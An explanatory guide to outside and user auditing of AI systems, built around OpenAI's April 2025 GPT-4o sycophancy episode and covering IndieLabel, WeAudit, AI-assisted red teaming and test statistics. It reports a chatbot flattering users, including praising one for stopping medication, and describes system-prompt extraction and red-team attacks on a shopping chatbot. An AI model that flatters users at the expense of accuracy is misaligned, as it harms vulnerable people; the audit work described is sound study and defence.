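# Auditing AI systems from outside: user and third-party audits, and protection for people who report harms

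## What outside auditing is, and who reports harm

Outside auditing means that people who do not build an AI system examine it or its developer's practices. These auditors include users, academics, journalists, campaign groups and specialist firms. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, trace the methods to investigative journalism, information security, finance, and the tests social scientists ran for discrimination in housing and hiring. Developers also test their own systems, but they have commercial reasons to release them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI still gets less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Employees and contractors are not outsiders, but they often learn of a danger first and know things that no test of the finished product can reveal.

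### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The release finished the next day, and users noticed almost at once that the replies had become gushing. One complained on X that the model felt "very yes-man like"; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Dozens of people posted examples on Reddit. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, described a screenshot in which ChatGPT warmly encouraged a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reported another in which the reply expressed pride in a user's decision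 to come off medication.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong inside the company. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had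 been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release then missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's standard test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people liked it. But people tend to like flattery, so the test was poorly suited to catching it. OpenAI had already prohibited sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

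*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the new version "off" and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The company released it anyway because its metrics were good. Users were therefore not the first to notice the fault, but managers who could overrule a few uneasy testers were unable to dismiss a weekend of public complaint.

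It also took luck. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault suited social media unusually well because it appeared to affect everyone, anybody could produce an example, and the examples were funny or alarming. A fault that affects a small group in long private conversations has none of these advantages. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders had received a run of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the writers were delighted, not complaining, and no withdrawal followed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Later that year OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000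 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused those signs, but a good average satisfaction score can hide a group that large.

### The basic terms

An *audit* is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, against a stated question or standard. For example, a user could run a small audit by writing fifty prompts to test whether a chatbot endorses stopping medication, then scoring every reply by a fixed rule. Posting one strange reply isn't systematic enough to count, though it may lead to an audit. Brundage and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call frontier AI auditing, which requires deep access to non-public information.

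Auditors differ in their relationship to the developer. A *first-party auditor* works for the developer, like the OpenAI team that tested GPT-4o's tone. A *second-party auditor* is a customer, such as a hospital that checks the AI note-taking tool it has licensed, or someone who works for a customer. A *third-party auditor* neither builds nor buys the system, and may audit it with or without an invitation. Facebook invited the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, did not need an invitation to examine YouTube's recommendations from the outside.

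Writers disagree on these labels. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts the Facebook assessment as third-party, but notes that others would hesitate because of who pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes anyone under contract to the developer as second-party, and Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* also puts independent auditors who cooperate with the developer in that category. Readers of an audit should therefore check who paid the auditor and who could have stopped publication, rather than rely on the label.

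In a *user audit*, non-specialists who use a system look for its harmful behaviour and describe it. The standard example is from Twitter, where a user noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool had kept a white face in a photograph and cut out a Black one. Other users posted their own test images and argued over the pattern. Twitter had said that it tested the tool for bias before using it.

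*Red teaming* means trying to make a system behave badly to find its weaknesses. Fortune (2025) reported that during the GPT-4o affair, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden system prompt, and then compared that text with the prompt in use after the rollback. Like anyone with a ChatGPT account, Pliny had only *black-box access*, which means being able to send inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internals, its training data or company records.

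A *flaw* is a property of a system that can cause harm, even if it hasn't yet. An *incident* is an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it. GPT-4o's tendency to praise bad decisions was a flaw. If a patient stopped taking a medicine after GPT-4o praised that decision, and then fell ill, that would be an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm.

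A *safe harbor* is a promise or legal rule that good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions will not be sued, prosecuted or banned. Good-faith testers aim to find and fix flaws, and take care not to harm users, data or services. The US Department of Justice offered limited protection of this kind in 2022 with guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still close a researcher's account. A *whistleblower* is an insider, usually an employee or contractor, who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation, for example, an engineer who tells a government agency that the employer's published safety claim is misleading. Whistleblower laws protect only some of these reports.

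### Who reports, and what each can show

People who report harms differ widely in the evidence they have and the risks they face. The contractors in the last row of the table do the developer's own work, such as rating a model's answers. Hired auditors have a separate row.

| Reporter | What they can see | What they can prove | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected user | Their own conversations, and what followed in their life | That the system gave a certain reply on a certain day; seldom how often it does so, or why | Privacy, since a transcript may contain health or family details; possibly the account |
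| Uninvited researcher | Replies to as many inputs as the account allows | That a behaviour recurs under stated conditions, and how often; not what the developer knew | The account, and other research that depends on it; time and money in a lawsuit |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract opens up, such as model internals, logs or staff interviews | Whether the developer's claims hold within the agreed scope | Future contracts; freedom to publish |
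| Employee or contractor | Internal test results, messages and decisions | What the company knew and when, if documents back the account | Job, equity and career; a lawsuit over confidentiality |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a hiring-software company that hired a consultancy to audit its product and then controlled how the findings were released. To reconstruct events at OpenAI, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom would speak only anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

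No single row in the table covers a whole case. For example, users could show that GPT-4o flattered them, but not that OpenAI had released it over an internal objection. An employee could describe the objection but could not see how the flattery affected users.

### From first notice to checked repair

The steps are much the same no matter who finds a problem. Someone notices it, tests it, documents it, decides how to protect the person reporting it, discloses it, and checks the fix.

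Noticing a problem is easy, but most casual reports don't test it well enough. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a single reply, good or bad, is not enough to tell whether a problem recurs. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a flaw-reporting system, gives this as a reason why software-security practice does not carry over neatly, since a model has no clear line between a compromised state and a sound one. The tester should repeat the prompt in fresh conversations and change one thing at a time. The account used can also affect the result. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so someone else testing with a new account might have failed to reproduce a real problem.

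Documentation means the full conversation, the exact date and time, the model's name and the settings. Dates matter because developers change models without renaming them. The April version of GPT-4o lasted less than a week, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not adequately described the changes.

People who report harms have to be protected before they disclose anything, because a name can't be made secret again once it is out. They can report anonymously, so that nobody learns who they are, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but keeps it secret. In either case, a transcript full of personal detail can reveal their identity.

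Someone who finds a flaw then has to decide whom to tell. Security researchers customarily use coordinated disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes as telling the vendor first and the public only after the vendor has had enough time to fix the flaw. The GPT-4o complainants skipped this process and posted publicly. Their posts did little damage, because the flaw was already reaching hundreds of millions of people and the posts gave attackers nothing to exploit. Posting a working method for extracting other people's data would be more dangerous, because attackers could use it before the vendor fixed the flaw.

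People who report harms tend to neglect the last step, checking the fix. The GPT-4o case shows why it matters. OpenAI announced that users were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler publicly asked whether the fix had worked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. An outsider who had saved prompts in April could at least have rerun them to see whether the model's behaviour had changed.

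### The case against listening to outsiders

The main objection to outside auditing, which has considerable merit, is that outsiders lack context and their bad reports use up staff time. With black-box access alone, an auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that the results depend heavily on which prompts the auditor chose. Some of the April 2025 posts came from people provoking the model for fun, with requests for monologues by unsavoury fictional characters, and staff would have had to separate those from the post by the person who really had stopped taking a medicine. Eticas Foundation concedes that audits without inside access do not aim to reach a conclusive verdict on a whole system.

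The main reply is that developers also lack context, and cannot easily hire people who have it. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Government testers have had the same trouble. The US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until the outside audit *Gender Shades* forced it to do so. NIST then found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

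Much of the wasted time comes from reports that nobody tested or dated, which a decent reporting form can discourage. Aggregated individual reporting, which pools many people's reports about one system, also spares staff from treating each report as a separate emergency. Some wasted time will remain even with both remedies, and it will burden a small developer more than OpenAI.

The evidence so far supports the reply on whether to listen to outsiders, but less so on whether to trust their explanations. While the rollback was still under way, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers had won OpenAI's side-by-side tests and then annoyed people once they were everywhere. The company's account three days later supported much of her guess, but outsiders learned about the new thumbs-up signal in the training only when OpenAI disclosed it.

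## Running an audit with ordinary users

User audits began without organisers. Shen and colleagues use the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for when people notice a system misbehaving in ordinary use and investigate it, often together. In the cases they studied, someone spotted a problem and told others, who argued over explanations and ran tests. On Yelp, for example, small business owners worked together to test whether the site's review filter was biased against businesses that did not advertise there. Sometimes the company then fixed the fault, though some audits ended before that point. The users chose what to investigate, unlike hired crowdworkers, who carry out small tasks that a researcher has designed.

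DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how users find harmful behavior in algorithms. They watched 23 people search Google Images for harmful results, asked them to keep a diary for 14 days, and then invited them to workshops to discuss some of the cases. The diaries contained 160 reports of possible harm related to gender, race, age, disability, religion and other characteristics. People's own experience of bias largely determined where they looked and how they interpreted the results, so a group's findings depend heavily on who is in it.

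### Extending one person's judgment with IndieLabel

One person can read only so many examples, and a developer can dismiss a handful as anecdotes. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a web tool that predicts what a person would think of thousands of examples they have never read. The researchers tried it on Perspective API, a model that scores how toxic online comments are and that publishers such as The New York Times used to help moderate comments.

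The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains that these comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic. IndieLabel then uses collaborative filtering, a method also used to recommend films, to predict the auditor's opinions from those of people who gave similar ratings. This works because Perspective's training data includes individual raters' scores as well as the averages. If the auditor's ratings resemble those of raters who saw no harm in a reclaimed slur, the tool predicts that the auditor would allow similar comments. Training this personal model takes about 30 seconds.

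Next, the auditor picks a topic, or defines one with a list of words, and sees a chart of the comments on which Perspective and the personal model disagree. The auditor reads some of these comments, selects the most revealing ones and writes a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The 17 non-technical people who tried IndieLabel found faults that expert audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective failed to flag veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

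The predictions can be wrong, most likely for someone whose views few of the original raters shared, so auditors should read the comments before reporting them. The method also needs a suitable dataset, which an outsider may struggle to get. Lam, Pan and colleagues later released a public version that sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of AI flaws (*Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*).

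A chatbot or image generator is harder to audit this way because users can type anything, so there is no fixed set of outputs to rate. In *WeAudit*, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for image generators in which auditors explore the system, inspect and compare its outputs, reflect on them, report, discuss and verify. Over several weeks, 45 students tried it and filed 164 reports. An organiser also has to recruit and brief people before the audit can start.

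### Recruit

The people who are easiest to recruit are usually wrong for the audit. Students can test an auditing tool, but a class of twenty-year-olds won't notice much of what a benefits chatbot gets wrong for pensioners. Organisers should decide whose experience is relevant, then recruit in places where those people can be found.

Volunteers also select themselves. DeVos and colleagues advertised on social media, on Craigslist and through local community groups, and 65 people filled in a screening form about their identity, politics, income, languages and technical confidence. The researchers tried to choose a varied group from this pool, but ended up with half as many men as women, despite inviting every man who completed the form. Nobody who applied described themselves as "very conservative". The researchers suspect that the topic matters less to people who aren't affected by bias.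 Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, may have had a similar problem in their AI workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. The sessions took place after school hours and may have attracted teachers who were already comfortable with AI.

Screening applicants and holding places for groups still missing help the organiser recruit a broader mix of users. Some gaps will remain, so the organiser should publish which groups took part and which did not. Even a well-chosen group of 20 or 30 people can show that a harm exists, but not how many of the system's users suffer it.

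### Brief

The organiser has to decide how much to tell participants about what to look for. DeVos and colleagues kept their definition of harm broad so that participants could apply their own ideas. A fixed list of failure types makes reports easier to sort, but participants may overlook anything that isn't on it.

Worked examples can also steer auditors toward problems the organiser already has in mind. In the trial by Deng and colleagues, the number of worked examples that students viewed correlated strongly with how much they reported (r = 0.769, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Some of that may reflect keen students doing more of everything. Students also copied the examples, and repeated reports of the organiser's own ideas add little. A sensible compromise is to take the examples from a different kind of system, so that auditors learn what a good report looks like without being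 told what to find.

### Explore

*Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes ordinary users who start audits on impulse, stop partway through and run several at once. Forcing them through a fixed sequence is probably a mistake, but beginners with no guidance at all tend to run out of ideas.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help ordinary users run an audit. They built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration and asked 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, to make a shopping chatbot fail. Each student had 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first. One tool suggested prompts, such as a question about which supplements could replace a mother's blood sugar medication. A second looked for failures in the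 finished conversation, and a third drafted the report.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that auditors rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way, so anyone planning a short session should expect many participants to have no success. The suggestions led to no type of attack that the class as a whole hadn't found without them, but they led more students to use the rarer types.

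The AI's suggestions could also narrow a student's thinking. Six students described getting stuck on the AI's ideas, and one noticed that their own prompts had begun to follow its style. But prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in sessions with AI help (12.9 per cent) than in those without (4.4 per cent), so some students may have learned from what they saw. Letting people try their own ideas first, and offering suggestions when they get stuck, should keep most of the benefit.

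### Compare

About 74 per cent of the reports in the *WeAudit* trial relied on comparisons between prompts. Comparison suits beginners because it turns a vague unease into something other people can check. For example, an auditor might ask an image generator for "a doctor" and then for "a nurse", and compare the two sets of pictures. Twenty male doctors and twenty female nurses would be much stronger evidence of gender bias than one picture of a male doctor.

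The same approach works for text. In one of Park and colleagues' attack strategies, the auditor sends two requests that differ only in one fact about the user, such as age, and compares the recommendations. Beginners often change more than one thing at a time, so the organiser should ask for matched pairs of prompts, with several outputs from each prompt.

### Reflect

Auditors then have to decide whether an output is harmful, and to whom. Zhao and colleagues showed teachers a maths problem about friends picking pineapples, which a chatbot had written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some teachers in one workshop saw no bias in it. An auditor from outside Hawai'i might well have thought the pineapples were a good local detail.

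This kind of judgment is the main reason to involve users, and AI help can weaken it. The failure-detecting tool in Park and colleagues' experiment flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and students chose the same type of failure as the tool for 96 per cent of those. Some students said it caught things they would have missed, while others said it flagged harmless replies. The students did not always follow the tool, since they counted only 51 attempts as successes.

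However, only the students judged whether their attacks had worked, and in the assisted sessions they could see the tool's assessment. Part of the rise from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent may therefore come from harsher judging rather than better attacks. To guard against this, auditors should write down their own verdict before they see any other, and someone who doesn't know which sessions had AI help should judge a sample of the conversations.

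### Report

People write too little without AI help. Their median report was 16 words long, which is rarely enough for a stranger to act on. AI drafts solved that problem, but students submitted 150 of 160 drafts without changing a word, and one student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping. A report can therefore read well even if no human has considered the finding, so an organiser who uses AI drafts should at least keep the auditor's own notes next to them.

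A structured form, like the one in *WeAudit*, gets more out of people than an empty box. A workable form could ask:

- What exactly did you type, and what came back? Attach the whole conversation or every image.
- What did you compare it with, and what differed?
- What is wrong with the output?
- Who could it hurt, and in what situation?
- How serious is that, and why?
- What should the system have done instead?
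- Does anything in your own background help you to judge this? (Optional.)
- Did an AI tool suggest the prompt, the verdict or the wording, and what did you change?

The question about background should be optional because the answer may identify the auditor. It is still worth asking because a developer may read a complaint about a Hawaiian proverb differently if it comes from someone who teaches Hawaiian.

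### Discuss

Discussion lets auditors share knowledge or experience that others in the group lack. DeVos and colleagues found it invaluable for interpreting results, and Deng and colleagues gave their students a forum for it. But a group may settle too early on the first speaker's view, or treat disagreement as a mistake to correct.

Some disagreements between auditors are worth reporting. When the IndieLabel auditors considered a slur against people with intellectual disabilities, some objected to it only when it was used to insult someone, while others wanted it removed in all cases. A developer has to choose between those policies, and averaging the two views would hide that choice. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors record their reasons and see how others in their community judged similar cases. It seems best to show auditors these other judgments after they have filed a first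 report, so that their first judgments are independent.

### Verify

Verification means checking whether the behaviour happens again when someone else reruns the prompts, and whether people agree that it is harmful. Organisers easily confuse these two checks.

Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to verify the students' reports. A second opinion helps catch careless or eccentric claims, but a majority vote is a poor way to decide whether something harms a minority. If nine verifiers have never heard of a stereotype and the tenth has lived with it, the tenth is probably right but will be outvoted. Deng and colleagues recognised this danger. Outvoting such people undermines the audit, because the organiser went to users for knowledge that most people don't have.

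When verifiers disagree, an audit can publish how they split and the dissenters' reasons. It can also give more weight to verifiers who know the subject. Zhao and colleagues suggest tiers of trust, in which newcomers start with simple tasks, such as checking facts, and earn a say in harder questions of interpretation. But someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and communities argue about that too.

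### What developers' staff needed before they could act

Ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI assessed the *WeAudit* reports, found them usable, and were interested in adding such reports to their regular testing. This is encouraging, but practitioners may call a report useful without changing a product because of it.

Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce, each for about an hour, and gave them a dashboard of the students' findings. Besides the list of failures, these practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested, including attempts that exposed no problem, because ten failures in twelve attempts and ten in a thousand call for different responses. One asked who had taken part and what the label "safety" covered. Another asked whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing moderation filter, since that determines what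 needs fixing.

The practitioners also wanted to replay an attack under the same conditions after a fix, to see whether it still worked. If AI tools helped with the audit, the record needs their versions as well as the chatbot's, because a drop in failures might only mean that the tool detecting them had changed. The practitioners wanted to know when the attack suggestions had last been updated, and one worried that AI-written prompts "converge upon averages".

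The four developers did not agree on what to tackle first. One started with the most frequent failures and another with the most severe, while a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. No single ranking can satisfy all of them, so it is better for the organiser to report frequency and severity separately and let recipients set their own priorities. Four people from one industry are too few to show what developers in general need, but most of their requests are easy to meet if the organiser plans for them from the start.

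### Audits that a community designs

The educators in Hawai'i took part in designing the auditing tools, whereas in everything described so far, researchers built the tools and users worked within them. In March 2025, Zhao and colleagues held four one-hour workshops at two elementary schools, one of which teaches some classes entirely in Hawaiian. The teachers discussed examples of AI output, then sketched the auditing tools they would want.

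One of the teachers' ideas was to trace where an AI answer came from. Traditional stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so there is often no single correct text to check an answer against. The teachers trusted a source if they knew who had written it and who had taught that person, so they asked for a genealogy of teachers. A general-purpose tool might not have served them, because ordinary citation tools don't provide this.

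These teachers mainly wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI for it at all, whereas most audits aim to get the developer to fix the product. They also hoped pupils could learn by flagging bad answers themselves. Some feared that outsiders would misuse any cultural material the teachers shared, so Zhao and colleagues proposed that the community keep the reports and sources on its own systems.

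The workshop participants disagreed about who should control the tool. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred each school to decide for itself. The researchers had planned to build a general tool for educators in Hawai'i but dropped the idea after listening to the participants. They published a design instead, so there is good evidence of what these 22 people want but none yet that such a tool finds more harm. Building the collection of trusted sources would also take a lot of local work.

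### Harm inside one person's conversations

Many chatbots now remember their users and adapt to them. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that most existing audits don't work for such systems. An auditor with a fresh account tests a version of the system that no regular user has. Two people from the same demographic group can also read the same reply differently, and one person's view can change. Someone might enjoy food suggestions based on their culture for months before finding them reductive. Cha concludes that many such harms appear only in a person's own continuing conversations. The argument does not cover slurs and other content that nearly everyone agrees is harmful.

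Cha argues that users would have to put up with harm, perhaps repeatedly, while a personalised system learned to avoid what upsets them. People whose views are far from the system's defaults would have to make more corrections and reveal more about themselves. Cha would instead let users mark a harmful moment as it happens and explain it only if they wish. They could also adopt or reject descriptions written by other users, so they wouldn't have to explain everything from scratch.

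Cha argues the point without testing it experimentally, and the GPT-4o affair only partly supports it, since memory sometimes made the flattery worse but many people saw it without any special history. Fresh accounts are still a good starting point. An organiser can then ask some volunteers to run the same prompts in their own accounts, and a consistent difference would suggest that personal history matters. Volunteers should choose which conversations to share and remove private details first. The conversations also need to be long enough for such harms to develop, unlike those in Park and colleagues' experiment, where students mostly sent single messages.

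### Pay and distress

User audits can easily become free labour for the developer. Deng and colleagues warn about this invisible work, and Zhao and colleagues add that it should not fall mainly on the marginalised groups whose knowledge the audit needs. The remedy is to pay people, but how they are paid affects the results. DeVos and colleagues paid $20 for an interview of about an hour, $25 for a workshop, and $5 for each diary entry up to a limit of $30. The 23 participants submitted 160 reports, so at least 22 went unpaid because of the limit. Zhao and colleagues gave each teacher a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop.

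Paying auditors for their time is usually fairer than paying for each report. Payment per report encourages auditors to pad their submissions. A bug bounty rewards only accepted findings, so it would have given nothing to the 35 students who never made the shopping chatbot fail. Their failed attempts were still useful, because the practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered. Auditors also deserve to hear what happened to their reports, even if the developer did nothing about them.

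Auditors' distress is harder to reduce. They may have to read abuse, look at violent images or, worse, think up the requests that produce them. AI tools that write the prompts might spare people that task, but someone still has to read the replies. Park and colleagues measured success and coverage, so their experiment doesn't show whether such tools make the work less distressing.

Some precautions take little effort. The recruitment notice should describe the worst material people are likely to see. Auditors should be able to refuse a topic, or stop altogether, without giving a reason or losing pay. Images can stay blurred until someone chooses to look, and sessions on upsetting subjects should be short, with a named person available afterwards. These measures can limit what the audit finds, because the people who best understand a form of abuse are often the ones it has hurt. If they would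 rather not look at it again, the organiser will have to do without their findings.

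## Designing an independent test from outside

To find out how often a harm happens, which a user audit can't show, a researcher has to turn a suspicion into a claim that a test could prove wrong. Suppose a pharmacist suspects that a chatbot is more likely to miss a dangerous drug combination when a cleaner asks about it than when a nurse does. The pharmacist has an ordinary account and no help from the developer.

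Before sending any prompts, the pharmacist should write down the question, the product, the number of responses, what counts as a warning, and what result would count as a failure. Without this plan, a pharmacist who finds that the warnings are fine could too easily report some other difference instead, such as cleaners getting shorter answers. Anyone who compares twenty features at the usual 5 per cent significance level can expect about one to differ by chance. Publishing a dated plan before the test lets readers check that the question didn't change.

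The plan also needs a rule for concluding that there is no meaningful difference between the two groups, because a test that finds no difference may simply have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, handles this by setting equivalence bounds in advance. The pharmacist might decide that a gap of less than 5 percentage points is too small to matter, and call the two groups equal only if the whole margin of error falls inside that limit. Some results will establish neither a difference nor equivalence, and the pharmacist should report those as inconclusive.

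### Choosing and pairing the prompts

Matched pairs of prompts work in formal tests as well as user audits. One version might read "I'm a nurse. Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and the other "I'm a cleaner. Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" If the chatbot warns nurses more often across many pairs, the occupation is the likely cause, since nothing else changed.

The feature should not change the right answer. Age would be a poor choice here, because the safe dose of a drug can depend on it. A nurse may reasonably get a more technical reply than a cleaner, but both need the warning.

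Pairs can also test for sycophancy. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 100 posts by people asking whether they had been in the wrong in a dispute, and paired each with a version rewritten to reverse who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is flattering the writer, which neither post could show by itself.

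The failure rate also depends on how the prompts are chosen. If the pharmacist chats with the product until it fails and then reports those conversations, the rate mostly reflects the pharmacist's persistence. It is better to draw drug combinations at random from a published list and copy the wording of real customers' questions. Hand-picked prompts are fine for red teaming, where one failure is a finding, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary users meet the problem.

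### How many responses a test needs

Suppose the chatbot really misses the warning in 10 per cent of replies to nurses and 15 per cent of replies to cleaners. The pharmacist wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, which statisticians call 80 per cent *power*, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent responses needed in each group:

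n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting a gap half as wide would take nearly four times as many responses. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

It is tempting to write 68 prompts and run each one ten times. But those 680 responses would not be independent, because a chatbot that misses the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin once will probably miss it again. Suppose responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. The number needed then grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

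1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The pharmacist now needs about 2,500 responses per group, from about 250 prompts. Even with unlimited repeats, the test would need about 200 different prompts, so with a small budget, adding new prompts is more useful than running many repeats. A few repeats are still worthwhile because they show whether the chatbot is consistent.

Professional evaluators also underestimate their margins of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Once he allowed for questions that shared a passage, the margin of error was three times as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 analysis which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

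Pairing helps the pharmacist because some drug combinations are harder than others for both groups. Miller explains that comparing the two answers to each question removes this shared variation. If the results for the two versions of a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, about 480 pairs, with each version run once, would give the same precision as 680 independent responses per group.

A test that finds no failures also needs a margin of error. If a chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So when 300 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of independent runs gives a good approximation of this limit. If the 300 runs were 30 prompts repeated ten times, with the same correlation as before, they would be equivalent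 to about 81 independent runs, and the limit would rise to nearly 4 per cent.

### Gathering the data

Researchers can send prompts through a product's ordinary website or app, or through its *programming interface* (API), which lets software query the model directly. They can also collect what the system has already produced for other people. Eticas Foundation compares several of these methods in its guide, and the table below shows the main trade-offs.

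| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct queries through the programming interface | How a model answers thousands of controlled prompts | How the consumer product behaves, with its own filters, memory and hidden instructions |
| Test accounts that pose as users | What the product returns to users with chosen characteristics | The effect of a real person's long history |
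| Scraping, in which software copies published outputs | What the system actually produced in public, and roughly how much | Private use, and anything deleted before collection |
| Data donated by users, for example through a browser extension | What real people received in everyday use | What happened to people who didn't volunteer, or why the system behaved as it did |

Test accounts let the researcher compare two accounts that differ in one respect and do exactly the same things. But they lack the cookies and other traces that a real person's browser builds up. The platform may also flag an automated account and give it results that no ordinary user would see.

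Donated data avoids that artificiality. Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension, for example, let volunteers report YouTube recommendations they regretted. But donors select themselves, as user auditors do, and every custom-built extension needs maintenance when the platform changes. Some researchers instead ask real people to follow a script, which suits systems that software can't easily test. Eticas Foundation used this approach to audit facial recognition in insurance, because earlier tests had overlooked people whose disabilities affect their appearance.

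Scraping and automated accounts may break a platform's terms of service. X sued one organisation over its data collection, and that organisation was later among those that counted Grok's images.

### When the programming interface and the product differ

Many researchers use the programming interface because it is cheap and easy to control, then describe the results as if they applied to the chatbot. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption between March and May 2026 by sending identical prompts through both the programming interface and the chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine standard tests.

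Their controls are a good model for anyone who uses test accounts. They opened 11 new accounts, switched off memory, and started a fresh chat for every question. They submitted each prompt by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to explain any difference between the answers. They switched off web search where they could. Gemini had no such switch, so they instructed it not to search, which is a weaker control.

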